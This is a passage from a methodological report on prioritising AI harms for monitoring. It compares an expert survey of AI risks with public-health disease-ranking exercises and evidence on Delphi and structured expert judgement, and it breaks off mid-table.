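The five risks are too close in mean severity to rank. The gap between first and fifth place is 0.05, and the experts who rated false information could have closed it by moving an average of five of their 100 points up one level. The groups rating each risk also differed, with 120 experts for dangerous capabilities and 71 for false information. A slightly more pessimistic group could produce a gap of this size even if the risks were equally severe.

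The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. All five ranges overlap, but a rough calculation that treats the groups of raters as independent suggests that the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is larger than chance would usually produce. The gaps among the other four risks are not. False information has a high mean because of the points raters gave to the middle levels. In a ranking by probability of catastrophe, it would come seventh at best, because AI systems pursuing their own goals (about 17%) and failures of governance (about 14%) would also rank above it. MIT's *Severity & Concern* web page charts the results and lets readers switch between the two rankings.

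Mean severity also treats the five levels as evenly spaced, although the damage they describe does not rise in equal steps. If every catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, the lowest amount that qualifies, catastrophes over the five years would account for $21.5 billion of the expected loss from dangerous capabilities and $12.8 billion of the expected loss from false information. A body that ranks by expected harm, as in the last section, should therefore use the full distributions, not the means.

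The finding that drew most attention was that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these chances, since they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and had a 10% chance each, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. The categories also overlap, so one attack could count under several of them.

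### Three measures and three lists

Under pragmatic mitigations, the mean expected severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, at least seven times the gap between first and fifth place. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%.

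The ranking changed when experts were asked about overall concern. Each expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people come to live with separate sets of facts because AI feeds each of them what they already believe. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

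| Measure | The five risks it selects |
|---|---|
| Mean severity, business as usual | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralization; false information |
| Probability of catastrophe after mitigations | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; power centralization |
| Experts' top concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks; power centralization; disinformation and influence; loss of consensus reality; dangerous capabilities |

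Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization are on every list. Six other risks each appear on only one.

Overreliance, which covers emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting AI in a medical emergency, ranked 8th among the experts' concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise because experts picked risks outside their own field that were prominent at the time, or because they cared about something the severity scale leaves out. The second explanation seems likely for overreliance, since dependence that makes millions of people slightly worse off has no obvious place on a scale of deaths, dollars and lost rights. A body that wants to monitor ongoing harms of this kind should not exclude them because of a low severity score.

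Ranking harms by the risk that remains after mitigation favours those that experts think ordinary measures do little to reduce, but a monitoring body may achieve more by monitoring a harm that responds to action. With mitigation, the estimated probability of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about 10 percentage points each. Saeri and colleagues note that a large fall could mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that work on it is already under way, or that it started high. Measuring the fall as a proportion of the starting probability partly corrects for the last of these. The probability fell by about 58% for competitive dynamics, 44% for dangerous capabilities and 39% for power centralization, so a high starting point is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

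The three risks that every measure selects would make an awkward monitoring list for a body with room for three categories. Dangerous capabilities require model tests, power centralization requires repeated measurement, and weapons and cyberattacks require both case counts (for AI-written malware) and tests (for biological weapons). Fraud and sexual deepfakes, which offered good value per analyst in the earlier example, belong to a single MIT subdomain that is on none of the three lists.

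### How far to trust the numbers

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts who answer only on their own subjects may be especially concerned about those subjects. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Many panellists are also co-authors of the paper. Burnham puts the number of co-authors at 188 in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The core team of five declared no competing interests and reported the answers only in aggregate.

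The team defends using specialists on the grounds that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is reasonable, but the panel was less specialised than it sounds. Judging by the demographic figures, the average expert claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. Experts had to give about 30 answers for each of those risks, including ratings of actors and sectors, so the average panellist faced some 250 judgements in the first round alone.

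Research on long-range forecasting has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues quote estimates from forecasting tournaments of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. They note that the comparison with their own results is difficult, because one tournament required 800 million deaths and their threshold was 1 million. They also describe their results as within an order of magnitude of forecasting platforms, citing a question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support for their results, because an order of magnitude is the difference between 20% and 2%, and 1,000 deaths is a far easier threshold to reach than a million.

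The size of the error matters even if it is the same for every risk. Dividing all 24 probabilities by ten would leave their order unchanged, but a body also has to compare these risks with fraud, for which it has recorded losses. The panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks equals about 4.6% a year. In the earlier example, a chance of a little over three in 1,000 a year was enough to put AI-assisted biological attack on the list. The panel's category is much broader, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but if a body copied the 4.6% into its calculation, that figure alone would decide the choice.

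The error is also unlikely to be uniform. Experts disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI systems with goals of their own, where they have no historical rates to start from, than about risks such as cybercrime. Slattery, one of the core team, told Burnham that the results are a guide to what experts think deserves attention now, not predictions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for a wider audience, goes further and argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. One framework it cites is a set of American guidelines for dams. Engineers can check estimates for dams against a long record of failures, whereas the paper describes the panel's figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

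The severity scale also introduces distortions. It defines a catastrophe as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which equates one death with $100,000. At the bottom of the "substantial" level, one casualty is equivalent to $1 million. Risks that mainly cost money can therefore reach the top level more easily than risks that mainly kill. Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. This gap appeared when the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a trial with six experts, because some existing harms cost more than $10 billion a year. The $20.9 billion in losses that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2025 would fall in the gap. The team judged that a sixth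 level would tire the experts without adding much precision, and that proper anchors would need their own Delphi study.

Some experts were unsure what they should count as harm. One who commented on AI that performs worse for some groups gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in certain patients, some of whom then die waiting for a transplant. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths or only the number above what the next-best test would have caused, and whether one company's losses cancel out another's gains. Answers to such questions could change a rating by a whole level. The scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, so the team left AI welfare out of its charts and warned against reading the topic's low score as a sign that it is unimportant.

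Broad categories cause a different problem, because they can combine risks that call for different data and different responses. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with a commercial chatbot. It also overlaps with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues assign harm to the weapons category if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, but they accept that an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Competitive dynamics raises a similar problem because Slattery described it to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so much of its severity presumably comes from the harms it leads to. The team says finer categories would have made a three-round survey unmanageable, and it proposes to look within the highest-priority risks next. A monitoring body could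 do this itself at modest cost by asking a smaller panel about the parts of two or three categories.

### Asking whether anyone can act

The survey provides evidence only on expected harm, one of the three factors that determine the value of monitoring a category. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not ask which measures would work or how easily each risk could be reduced, and that decision-makers might reasonably prioritize a moderate risk that is easy to fix. The two scenarios partly fill this gap by showing how much difference experts expect a general effort to make, but they do not show whether that effort would depend on anyone monitoring the harm.

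Participants in an earlier ranking exercise did consider countermeasures. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop at University College London where 31 people from universities, government and business ranked 20 crimes that AI might enable. They considered the harm each crime would do, the profit for the criminal, how achievable it was and how easily it could be defeated. Impersonation with fake audio or video was among the crimes of greatest concern. "Burglar bots", small robots that enter a house through the letterbox or cat flap, ranked low, partly because a cage over the letterbox would stop them. The concern about impersonation looks justified now that the FBI receives complaints of cloned voices, but one accurate judgement out of 20 is little evidence for the method. The participants also met face to face, without the anonymity of a Delphi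 panel.

The workshop gave a crime higher priority if it was hard to defeat. A monitoring list should also consider why it is hard to defeat. If no countermeasure exists, better figures will prevent little harm, and the money may be better spent on research. If countermeasures exist but criminals change their methods faster than banks or police find out, defenders need timely monitoring. Cloned-voice fraud is probably closer to the second case, because banks can interrupt it.

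A body that runs its own Delphi survey could ask the people who would receive its findings what they would do if cases of each harm doubled, and how much of the harm that would prevent. It should ask what they expect to do rather than what they ought to do. Ojanen and colleagues asked their panel to rate separately how desirable and how probable AI policies were, and found that the experts often thought the policies they wanted, such as more participation by citizens, were unlikely to happen.

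## Scoring against weighted criteria: exercises by public-health agencies

The experts in MIT's survey estimated how severe each risk might be. A monitoring body also needs to know how fast a harm is spreading, whom it hurts and whether anyone already tracks it. Weighted-criteria scoring combines such considerations in one number. Assessors rate every candidate on several criteria, multiply each rating by a weight for that criterion's importance, and add the results. Public-health agencies call this method multi-criteria decision analysis and have often used it to decide which infections to put under surveillance, which means continuously collecting and studying data on cases.

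No version of the method has become standard. *Best practices in ranking communicable disease threats* (O’Brien, Taft and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 17 ranking studies that used five methodologies and found none superior. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, based a handbook and spreadsheet on the features these studies shared. A French exercise that followed the ECDC's method shows how each step works.

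### How France ranked 95 infections

In October 2022, the French health ministry asked the High Council for Public Health, an independent advisory body, for a list of priority infectious diseases. *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective* (Ploin, Alexandre and colleagues, 2024) describes how the council produced the list.

A committee of 17 specialists first listed the candidate diseases. They drew on the diseases that French doctors must report, diseases with a national reference laboratory, earlier priority lists and a textbook. This gave 94 diseases or groups of diseases. They then added "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future epidemic from an unknown source.

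The committee then chose ten criteria. To set the weights, the council asked its 130 expert members to divide 100 points among the criteria, and 77 returned valid answers.

| Criterion | Mean weight |
|---|---|
| Case fatality rate (share of patients who die) | 16.09 |
| Potential to emerge and spread | 12.82 |
| Impact on the healthcare system | 12.21 |
| Impact on the individual patient | 10.36 |
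| Impact on society | 9.65 |
| Impact on socially vulnerable groups | 8.72 |
| Incidence (new cases a year per 100,000 people) | 8.71 |
| Unmet need for treatment | 8.43 |
| Unmet need for prevention | 7.53 |
| Unmet need for surveillance | 5.47 |

A different group, 98 physicians nominated by medical societies, scored the diseases. ECDC's handbook (2017) recommends separating weighting from scoring to reduce bias, since a specialist who does both can give more weight to the criteria on which the disease she specialises in scores highly. The physicians received links to factsheets and rated the diseases in random sets of 19, until each disease had 50 ratings. Four epidemiologists supplied the figures for incidence and case fatality.

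Each rating had four levels, which the team converted to 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. A disease with a high case fatality rate therefore received 16.09 points on that criterion, one with a moderate rate about 8, and one with a low rate less than 1. The maximum total across all criteria was 100.

Fifteen entries scored above 40, the team's threshold for high priority. Viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola, scored highest among the known diseases (62.9), followed by a group of common respiratory viruses (56.0) and mosquito-borne viruses such as dengue (55.7). Four physicians had given unusually high ratings, but excluding their ratings would have moved one high-priority entry by two places and four others by one. This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on a few raters. The team's quality checks did not cover the weights or the conversion to numbers.

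The ranking is less useful for choosing what to monitor than it looks, because unmet need for surveillance had the lowest weight of all the criteria. Of the ten entries that scored highest on it, only Disease X and highly drug-resistant bacteria made the high-priority list. The others included scabies, tick-borne infections and Chagas disease. French surveillance already covers 43 of the 46 known diseases in the two priority groups, which Ploin and colleagues find reassuring, but high coverage was likely because they took many of their candidates from existing surveillance lists.

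### Three AI harms scored by hand

The same arithmetic works for AI harms. The ratings and weights below are illustrative, and the numbers for each level are the French ones.

| Criterion and weight | Cloned-voice fraud | AI-assisted biological attack | Biased benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of one event (40) | Low: 40 × 0.05 = 2 | High: 40 × 1 = 40 | Moderate: 40 × 0.5 = 20 |
| Spread (35) | High: 35 × 1 = 35 | Minimal: 35 × 0.005 = 0.2 | Moderate: 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 |
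| Need for surveillance (25) | Moderate: 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 | Moderate: 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 | High: 25 × 1 = 25 |
| Total | 49.5 | 52.7 | 62.5 |

A body with room for two categories would monitor biased decisions and biological attack. But the order depends on the weights, and biased decisions, biological attack and fraud can each come first without any new evidence about them. If the body doubled the weight for severity to 80, biological attack would come first with 92.7 points, ahead of biased decisions (82.5) and fraud (51.5). If it doubled the weight for spread instead, fraud would come first with 84.5, ahead of biased decisions (80) and biological attack (52.9).

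A smaller change would be enough, because biological attack overtakes biased decisions once the weight for severity reaches about 60, 50% more than before. Individual experts easily differ by this much. The French weights for case fatality had a standard deviation of 7.12, so an expert one standard deviation above the mean gave it 44% more points than average.

The ranking also depends on the values assigned to the levels. With evenly spaced values (0, one third, two thirds and 1) and the original weights, biased decisions score 75, fraud 65 and biological attack 56.7, so fraud takes second place on the list. The French values heavily penalise anything below moderate. The ECDC handbook starts from similar values but takes their logarithms before adding them, which makes the steps more even, whereas Ploin and colleagues added the values directly.

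### How far the Belgian ranking moved

Sciensano, Belgium's public-health institute, tested how much such choices affect a ranking of 98 diseases. *Prioritisation for future surveillance, prevention and control of 98 communicable diseases* (Klamer, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2018 exercise, which used 18 criteria in five groups. Eighty experts weighted the criteria and 37 scored the diseases. Whooping cough ranked first, followed by HIV, hepatitis C and hepatitis B.

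The team then changed one part of the method at a time and counted how many diseases dropped out of the top 20. The paper mentions eight alternative analyses, but its table shows only seven, plus the default.

| Change to the method | Top-20 diseases replaced |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' weights only | 0 |
| Microbiologists' weights only | 0 |
| Weights only from experts who passed a consistency check | 0 |
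| Extra criterion for future risk | 1 |
| Epidemiologists' weights only | 2 |
| Weights not adjusted for the size of each group of criteria | 6 |
| Different numbers for the answer categories | 6 |

The choice of experts made little difference, probably because each of the 18 weights is a small part of the total. In the AI example, with three criteria, one weight could decide the ranking. The arithmetic made more difference, but most of the diseases that displaced others were already in the top 29. Klamer and colleagues therefore consider their two highest priority groups fairly robust and advise readers not to attach much importance to exact positions within a group.

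Missing data affected some scores more than others. Experts could leave questions blank, and on average only 13 of the 37 answered for "events requiring public health action", one of the two criteria with the highest weights. Infections caught in hospital received an average of 17 answers, and six of them had the most uncertain scores. One of these, invasive *Klebsiella* infection, rose to eighth place when the team added future risk. Diseases with no evidence of a rising or falling trend received a default of five points, which equals the full width of the low-priority band (17 to 22).

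Adding scores can also favour diseases that hardly occur. Klamer and colleagues acknowledge that a severe disease with no Belgian cases can rank too high, because points for severity do not depend on whether anyone falls ill. Biological attack got its 52.7 points this way. In the formula for the value of monitoring, a zero for any factor makes the whole value zero. An East African exercise, *Prioritisation and risk ranking of epidemic-prone diseases*, multiplied epidemic potential by severity instead of adding them. But multiplication makes the result depend heavily on very small numbers. If "minimal" spread were worth 0.001 instead of 0.005, the product for biological attack would fall by 80%, while its sum would barely change.

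### Criteria that count the same thing twice

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public-health institute, ranked 127 pathogens in 2011. *Communicable Diseases Prioritized for Surveillance and Epidemiological Research* (Balabanova, Gilsdorf and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. The institute scored each pathogen −1, 0 or +1 on ten criteria, down from twelve in a 2004 exercise. Staff proposed the scores and recorded their evidence, then ten internal and ten external experts revised the scores in a modified two-round Delphi process. A group of 86 experts, including these 20, weighted the criteria from 0 to 10.

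The highest of four priority groups contained 26 pathogens, among them HIV, tuberculosis, influenza and hepatitis C. *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, and hantavirus, which people catch from rodents, ranked higher than in 2004, when both were medium priority. As a result of the exercise, the institute began strengthening surveillance and research for pathogens whose importance it thought Germany had overlooked.

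Four of the ten criteria give common diseases higher scores. Incidence does so directly. Absence from work or school, healthcare use and long-term illness do so indirectly, because the experts judged their totals across the population. The four criteria carry 27 of the 69 points of median weight (39%), compared with 13% for case fatality. An agency should decide deliberately whether to give common diseases this much weight.

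ECDC advises that criteria should be independent. In the Belgian exercise, incidence correlated with absenteeism, costs and healthcare use. Absenteeism and costs correlated with the other criteria in almost the same way, which Klamer and colleagues attribute largely to a lack of accurate data on either. They still conclude that no criterion was redundant. That conclusion seems generous, since two criteria that experts cannot tell apart add little information. The Belgian method did limit the effect of overlap by dividing each group's weight among its criteria. Adding another measure of cost would not increase the total weight of the group for impact on society, although cost would take up a larger share of it.

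Double counting would be easy with AI harms. If the body in the example added "number of complaints" as a fourth criterion with a weight of 35, and gave each harm the same rating as it did for spread, the effect would be the same as doubling the weight for spread, and fraud would come first.

### One disease, three rankings

The three countries are neighbours with similar health systems, but their lists differ considerably.

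| Disease | Germany, 2011 | Belgium, 2018 | France, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | Medium (third of four groups) | 1st of 98 | 65th, not a priority |
| HIV | Highest | 2nd | 28th, low priority |
| Hepatitis C | Highest | 3rd | 59th, not a priority |
| Rabies | High (second of four groups) | Very low | 12th, high priority |
| Seasonal influenza | Highest | Very high | 5th, high priority |

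Some of these differences reflect local conditions and the years between the studies, but the criteria also matter. Vaccination makes a disease rarer and so lowers its score, even though the disease could return if vaccination stopped. Balabanova and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results. The Belgian team tried to correct for it by giving credit to diseases in the national vaccination programme, and six of its top nine diseases were vaccine-preventable.

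An AI monitoring body could make the same mistake. If its warnings helped banks stop cloned-voice fraud, the fraud would score lower at the next review, and the body might drop the category because monitoring had worked. It should therefore score such a harm at the level it would probably reach without monitoring. The differences between the three countries are also a reason to check the criteria behind another organisation's ranking before copying it.

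### A version that takes two days

Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed a simpler tool for countries with little data on zoonoses, diseases that pass between animals and people. *Prioritizing Zoonoses* (Rist, Arriola and Rubin, 2014) suggests that a group of six to 12 people, drawn equally from human and animal health agencies, rank 15 to 30 diseases on five to nine criteria. For each criterion, the group writes one question it can answer with available data, such as "Is the case fatality rate greater than 10%?" The members rank the criteria by comparing them in pairs. With five criteria, the top one gets a weight of 5 and the bottom one a weight of 1.

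In the worked example, rabies scores 5 for severity because it kills more than 10% of patients, and 2 because both human and animal laboratories can diagnose it. Its total is 8 out of a possible 15, so the remaining point must come from epidemic potential, the criterion with a weight of 1. The group can finish its part in a day, and a facilitator needs up to another day to calculate the ranking.

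Scoring this quickly loses information. A disease that kills 9% of patients scores zero for severity, the same as one that kills nobody. Turning ranks into weights also discards how strongly the group felt, so severity gets a third of the points whether members thought it slightly or vastly more important than everything else. The laboratory question gives points to diseases that agencies can already detect, while the French criterion for surveillance gave points to diseases that agencies were missing. A monitoring body has reasons to value both existing data, which make a category cheaper to follow, and gaps in the data, but it should score them separately.

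Rist and colleagues also compare ten earlier exercises, which differ at every step. The number of criteria ranges from three in a New Zealand study of wildlife diseases to 57 in a European study of animal diseases. The New Zealand study weighted all criteria equally and had one person score each pathogen, whereas one North American study derived its weights from a survey of 1,539 members of the public. All ten exercises relied on expert opinion at some stage. Methods also vary in emergency planning. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies* reports that 97% of the studies it covers weighted their criteria, but only 28% used a weighted sum, and a tenth did not report how they calculated the result.

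*Multisectoral prioritization of zoonotic diseases in Uganda, 2017* describes testing a ranking from the zoonoses tool by recalculating the scores with equal weights, then removing each of the five criteria in turn. Any monitoring body could do this in a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

### Who sets the weights

ECDC had two panels weight the same six criteria. The first panel gave economic impact 23.5% of the total weight and the second gave it 12.3%, which moved it from second place to fourth. The agency attributes the difference mainly to the change of experts, although the panels also used different survey methods. In Germany, clinicians gave incidence a median weight of 5.5, and epidemiologists gave it 8. For absence from work or school, the clinicians' median was 8 and the epidemiologists' was 5. Only eight clinicians took part, so their medians are rough.

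Countries also disagree on how to weight criteria. *Prioritisation of zoonotic diseases for coordinated surveillance systems* lists the weights that European governments gave to four criteria. The Netherlands gave 10 points to the first and 45 to the second, while Norway gave them 40 and 20.

A large panel reduces the influence of any one member. In the French exercise, which had 77 experts, the average weight for case fatality has a standard error of about 0.8 points, or 5%. But a panel made up entirely of fraud investigators would also produce a stable average, though a different one. A body can check whether its ranking depends on who is on the panel by calculating the ranking separately for each profession, as Klamer and colleagues did. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* reports that the World Health Organization's ranking of drug-resistant bacteria also included comparisons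 between experts from richer and poorer countries and from different regions.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. People who think no amount of fraud is as bad as a mass-casualty attack will object to this whatever the weights are. *Canada's 2025 AMR priority pathogens*, which ranks microbes that resist treatment, checks its weighted sum against an outranking method, which compares pathogens in pairs to see whether one consistently beats the other across the criteria. If the two methods give different lists, the choice between them depends on whether such trade-offs are acceptable.

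### Where to cut the list

France's upper threshold of 40 falls in a natural gap between the lowest-scoring high-priority disease, at 43.3, and the next disease, plague, at 39.8. There is no such gap around the lower threshold of 25, where the nearest scores are 25.2 and 24.5. Ploin and colleagues acknowledge that both thresholds are debatable. Germany divided its 100-point scale into four equal bands, and Belgium used a statistical procedure that minimises the differences within each group.

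None of these methods takes account of how many diseases the agency has the capacity to follow. A body with six analysts gains little from learning that 26 categories belong in the highest group. If it fixes the number of places beforehand, it can concentrate on the candidates just above and below the cutoff. In France, this would have drawn attention to an odd result, in which tuberculosis that responds to antibiotics is a high priority with 43.7 points, while drug-resistant tuberculosis, which is harder to treat, misses the cutoff with 37.2.

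### A place for the unknown

In 2018, the World Health Organization added Disease X to its priority list as a placeholder for a threat that nobody has identified. *Beyond the Unknown* quotes the definition, under which the name represents the knowledge that a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease could start a serious international epidemic.

Ploin and colleagues had no case fatality rate for Disease X, so they calculated its score at each of the four fatality levels. The scores ranged from 59.4 to 75.4, and Disease X ranked first or second at every level. It earned about 79% of the available points on the eight criteria that the physicians rated. An unknown disease by definition has no vaccine, treatment or surveillance system, so it was unlikely to score badly. Its rank is therefore weak evidence of how much to spend on it.

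A placeholder is useful only if it changes what work is done. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* describes how CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, invests in both vaccines for named viruses and technologies that could be adapted quickly to a new one. According to *Confronting the known unknown*, the World Health Organization's 2024 strategy goes further and recommends research on whole families of pathogens, so that work on one member helps against its relatives.

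An AI monitoring body could use both ideas. It could set aside time for open-ended searching as its placeholder, without scoring that time against the other categories. It could also define some categories by a shared method, such as impersonation with synthetic media, so that a new kind of fake would fall into an existing category.

### Which criteria suit AI harms

Of the criteria used for diseases, spread, severity and need for surveillance carry over best to AI. A monitoring body can judge spread from the growth in complaints and the availability of the tools, though the FBI has only one year of separate AI figures. Severity can be measured in familiar units such as dollars and deaths. Judging the need for surveillance requires no case counts, because the body can ask who already collects data on each harm. This criterion deserves far more weight than the 5% it received in France. Impact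 on vulnerable groups can be measured where records include the victim's age, as the FBI's do.

Incidence and case fatality, which have a quarter of the weight in the French exercise, are much harder to apply to AI harms. For cloned-voice fraud, the equivalent of case fatality is the share of calls that end in a loss, and nobody knows how many calls there are. For biological attacks, there are no AI-assisted cases from which to calculate a rate. Figures for the burden on banks, courts and police are also scarce, and the Belgian results suggest that experts asked to rate it would probably leave blanks or guess. Unmet need for prevention is measurable but can mislead, because it gives points to harms that nobody can yet do anything about.

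When data are missing, a body can use rules of thumb. *Transforming One Health in India* reports that participants in an Indian exercise ranked diseases with too little data by simple rules, based on what they knew of the country's health services and vaccination. The French treatment of Disease X is more transparent because it shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose the body in the example did not know how widespread biased benefit decisions were. They would score 45.2 and rank last if their spread were minimal, but score 80 and rank first if it were high. The body should then try to measure their spread before it settles the list.

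## Experiments on whether group rankings can be trusted

A Delphi survey or a weighted sum produces a ranking even when the panel knows little. Researchers have tested group judgement by giving panels questions with known answers and by checking whether people who rank the same risks by different procedures reach the same order. The first test is stronger, but known answers are hardest to find for the rarest harms.

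### Agreement and accuracy in Delphi experiments

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which experts answered a series of questionnaires, with feedback between rounds. According to *The Delphi Technique*, a later overview, RAND's first notable panel considered bombing strategy as Soviet planners would see it. Nobody could look up the right answer, so a trial of this kind could show that the experts' opinions converged, but not that they became more accurate.

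*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments in which RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses. Between rounds, they saw the group's median and the range that contained the middle half of the answers.

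The students' answers converged more than they improved. After feedback, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and was no better or worse on 80. In the first round, a wide spread of answers usually meant a large error. By the second round, the spread had shrunk more than the error, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Anyone who judged the second-round answers by how closely the students agreed would have overestimated their accuracy.

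Much of the improvement occurred because the students who kept their first answers had been more accurate from the start. Suppose the true figure is 90, five students keep their answer of 100, and five others average 200. The group's average is 150. If the second five all move to 150, the average falls to 125, which is closer to the truth. But if the true figure were 210, the same movement would make the group less accurate. An AI panel's estimates for biological attack would therefore improve in this way only if the experts who kept their first estimates knew more than the others, and there are no past cases to show whether they do.

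Dalkey also compared Delphi with discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered 20 questions, and each group alternated between questionnaires and structured meetings. The questionnaires were more accurate on 13 questions and the meetings on seven. If the two methods were equally accurate, the questionnaires would do at least this well about 13% of the time by chance. In another experiment, 23 people made estimates, saw the medians and then talked in groups of two or three. This feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, whereas the discussion that followed improved nine and worsened eight.

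Students' confidence ratings did not identify the best estimators, but the group's average confidence on a question did indicate how accurate the group's answer would be. A monitoring body could collect confidence ratings for every harm and treat a ranking as provisional where average confidence is low or first-round answers vary widely.

Gene Rowe and George Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews the later experiments. It compares Delphi with ordinary meetings and with "statistical groups", whose members answer separately and never see one another's answers, as in a single-round survey. Their *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) also lists comparisons with the nominal group technique, in which people discuss the feedback in person but make their final estimates alone.

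| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary meetings | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Nominal group technique | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging separate answers, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats meetings is weaker, because it would win at least five of six comparisons by chance about 11% of the time. The 2001 chapter counts one tie with meetings instead of two. A tally of wins also doesn't show how large the advantage is, and Rowe and Wright describe Delphi as only "somewhat more accurate" than statistical groups.

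Few Delphi studies can be checked for accuracy. RAND reported in the 1970s that organisations had published hundreds of them, but the 1999 review found only 27 evaluative studies, according to *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that the few validation studies often don't describe the relevant conditions.

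The results of these experiments conflict on why Delphi works. When RAND's students reconsidered their answers without feedback, the medians did not improve. But Rowe and Wright cite two later experiments in which people who received feedback were no more accurate, or even less accurate, than people who simply thought again. They suspect the feedback was too limited, since it was usually an average without any arguments. In their own 1996 experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only averages, but their changes tended to be improvements. RAND found no benefit from sharing reasons, but the balance of evidence still favours including them, as MIT's survey of AI risks did, because people who see only an average have little to go on except the majority's view.

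Adding rounds doesn't always improve a group's judgement. In one experiment, quality rose until the fourth round, while in another, accuracy peaked at the third and then fell. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, a review for writers of medical guidelines, concludes that repeated rounds probably bring opinions together but may not make the group more accurate. Rowe and Wright suggest panels of five to 20 people. Experiments with panels of three to 11 found no clear effect of size, although the error of RAND's student groups was still falling at 29 members. A monitoring body probably doesn't need hundreds of experts to get most of the benefit.

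The group does need experts who know the harms they are ranking. Most experiments used students, but one that Rowe and Wright describe used staff of a computing company and naval personnel. These participants became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Fraud investigators might therefore become worse at judging AI-assisted biological attacks as they respond to one another's guesses. Letting experts skip unfamiliar harms is safer, even if that leaves fewer answers for each harm.

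Sackman (1974) was much harsher in *Delphi Assessment*. He called conventional Delphi unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated", and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaire methods for everything except informal exploration. The later comparisons weaken his case where the task is to estimate a fact, but they do not rebut it for most published Delphi studies, whose questions have no known answer.

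### Giving more weight to experts who score well

Delphi normally counts every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which the organisers mix with the questions they care about. Calibration questions come from the same field and have answers that the experts do not know but the organisers can check. Experts give a best guess and state their uncertainty, for example as a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) mention the model's use in aviation safety, public health and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

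*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains the two scores. Calibration, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy, measures how well an expert's stated probabilities fit the outcomes. Roughly, it is the chance of a fit at least this poor if the expert's probabilities were right. Informativeness measures how narrowly the expert concentrates her probability compared with a distribution spread over all plausible answers. The model multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and can exclude experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

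Suppose three experts each give 90% ranges for ten figures about online fraud. In this simplified version, an expert's calibration is the probability of at least as many misses as they had, if each range had a 10% chance of missing the true figure. Informativeness is 0.9 × ln(0.9/w) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − w)), where w is the share of plausible values that each range covers.

| Expert | Misses | Share covered (w) | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
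|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.65 | 1.76 | 1.14 | 83% |
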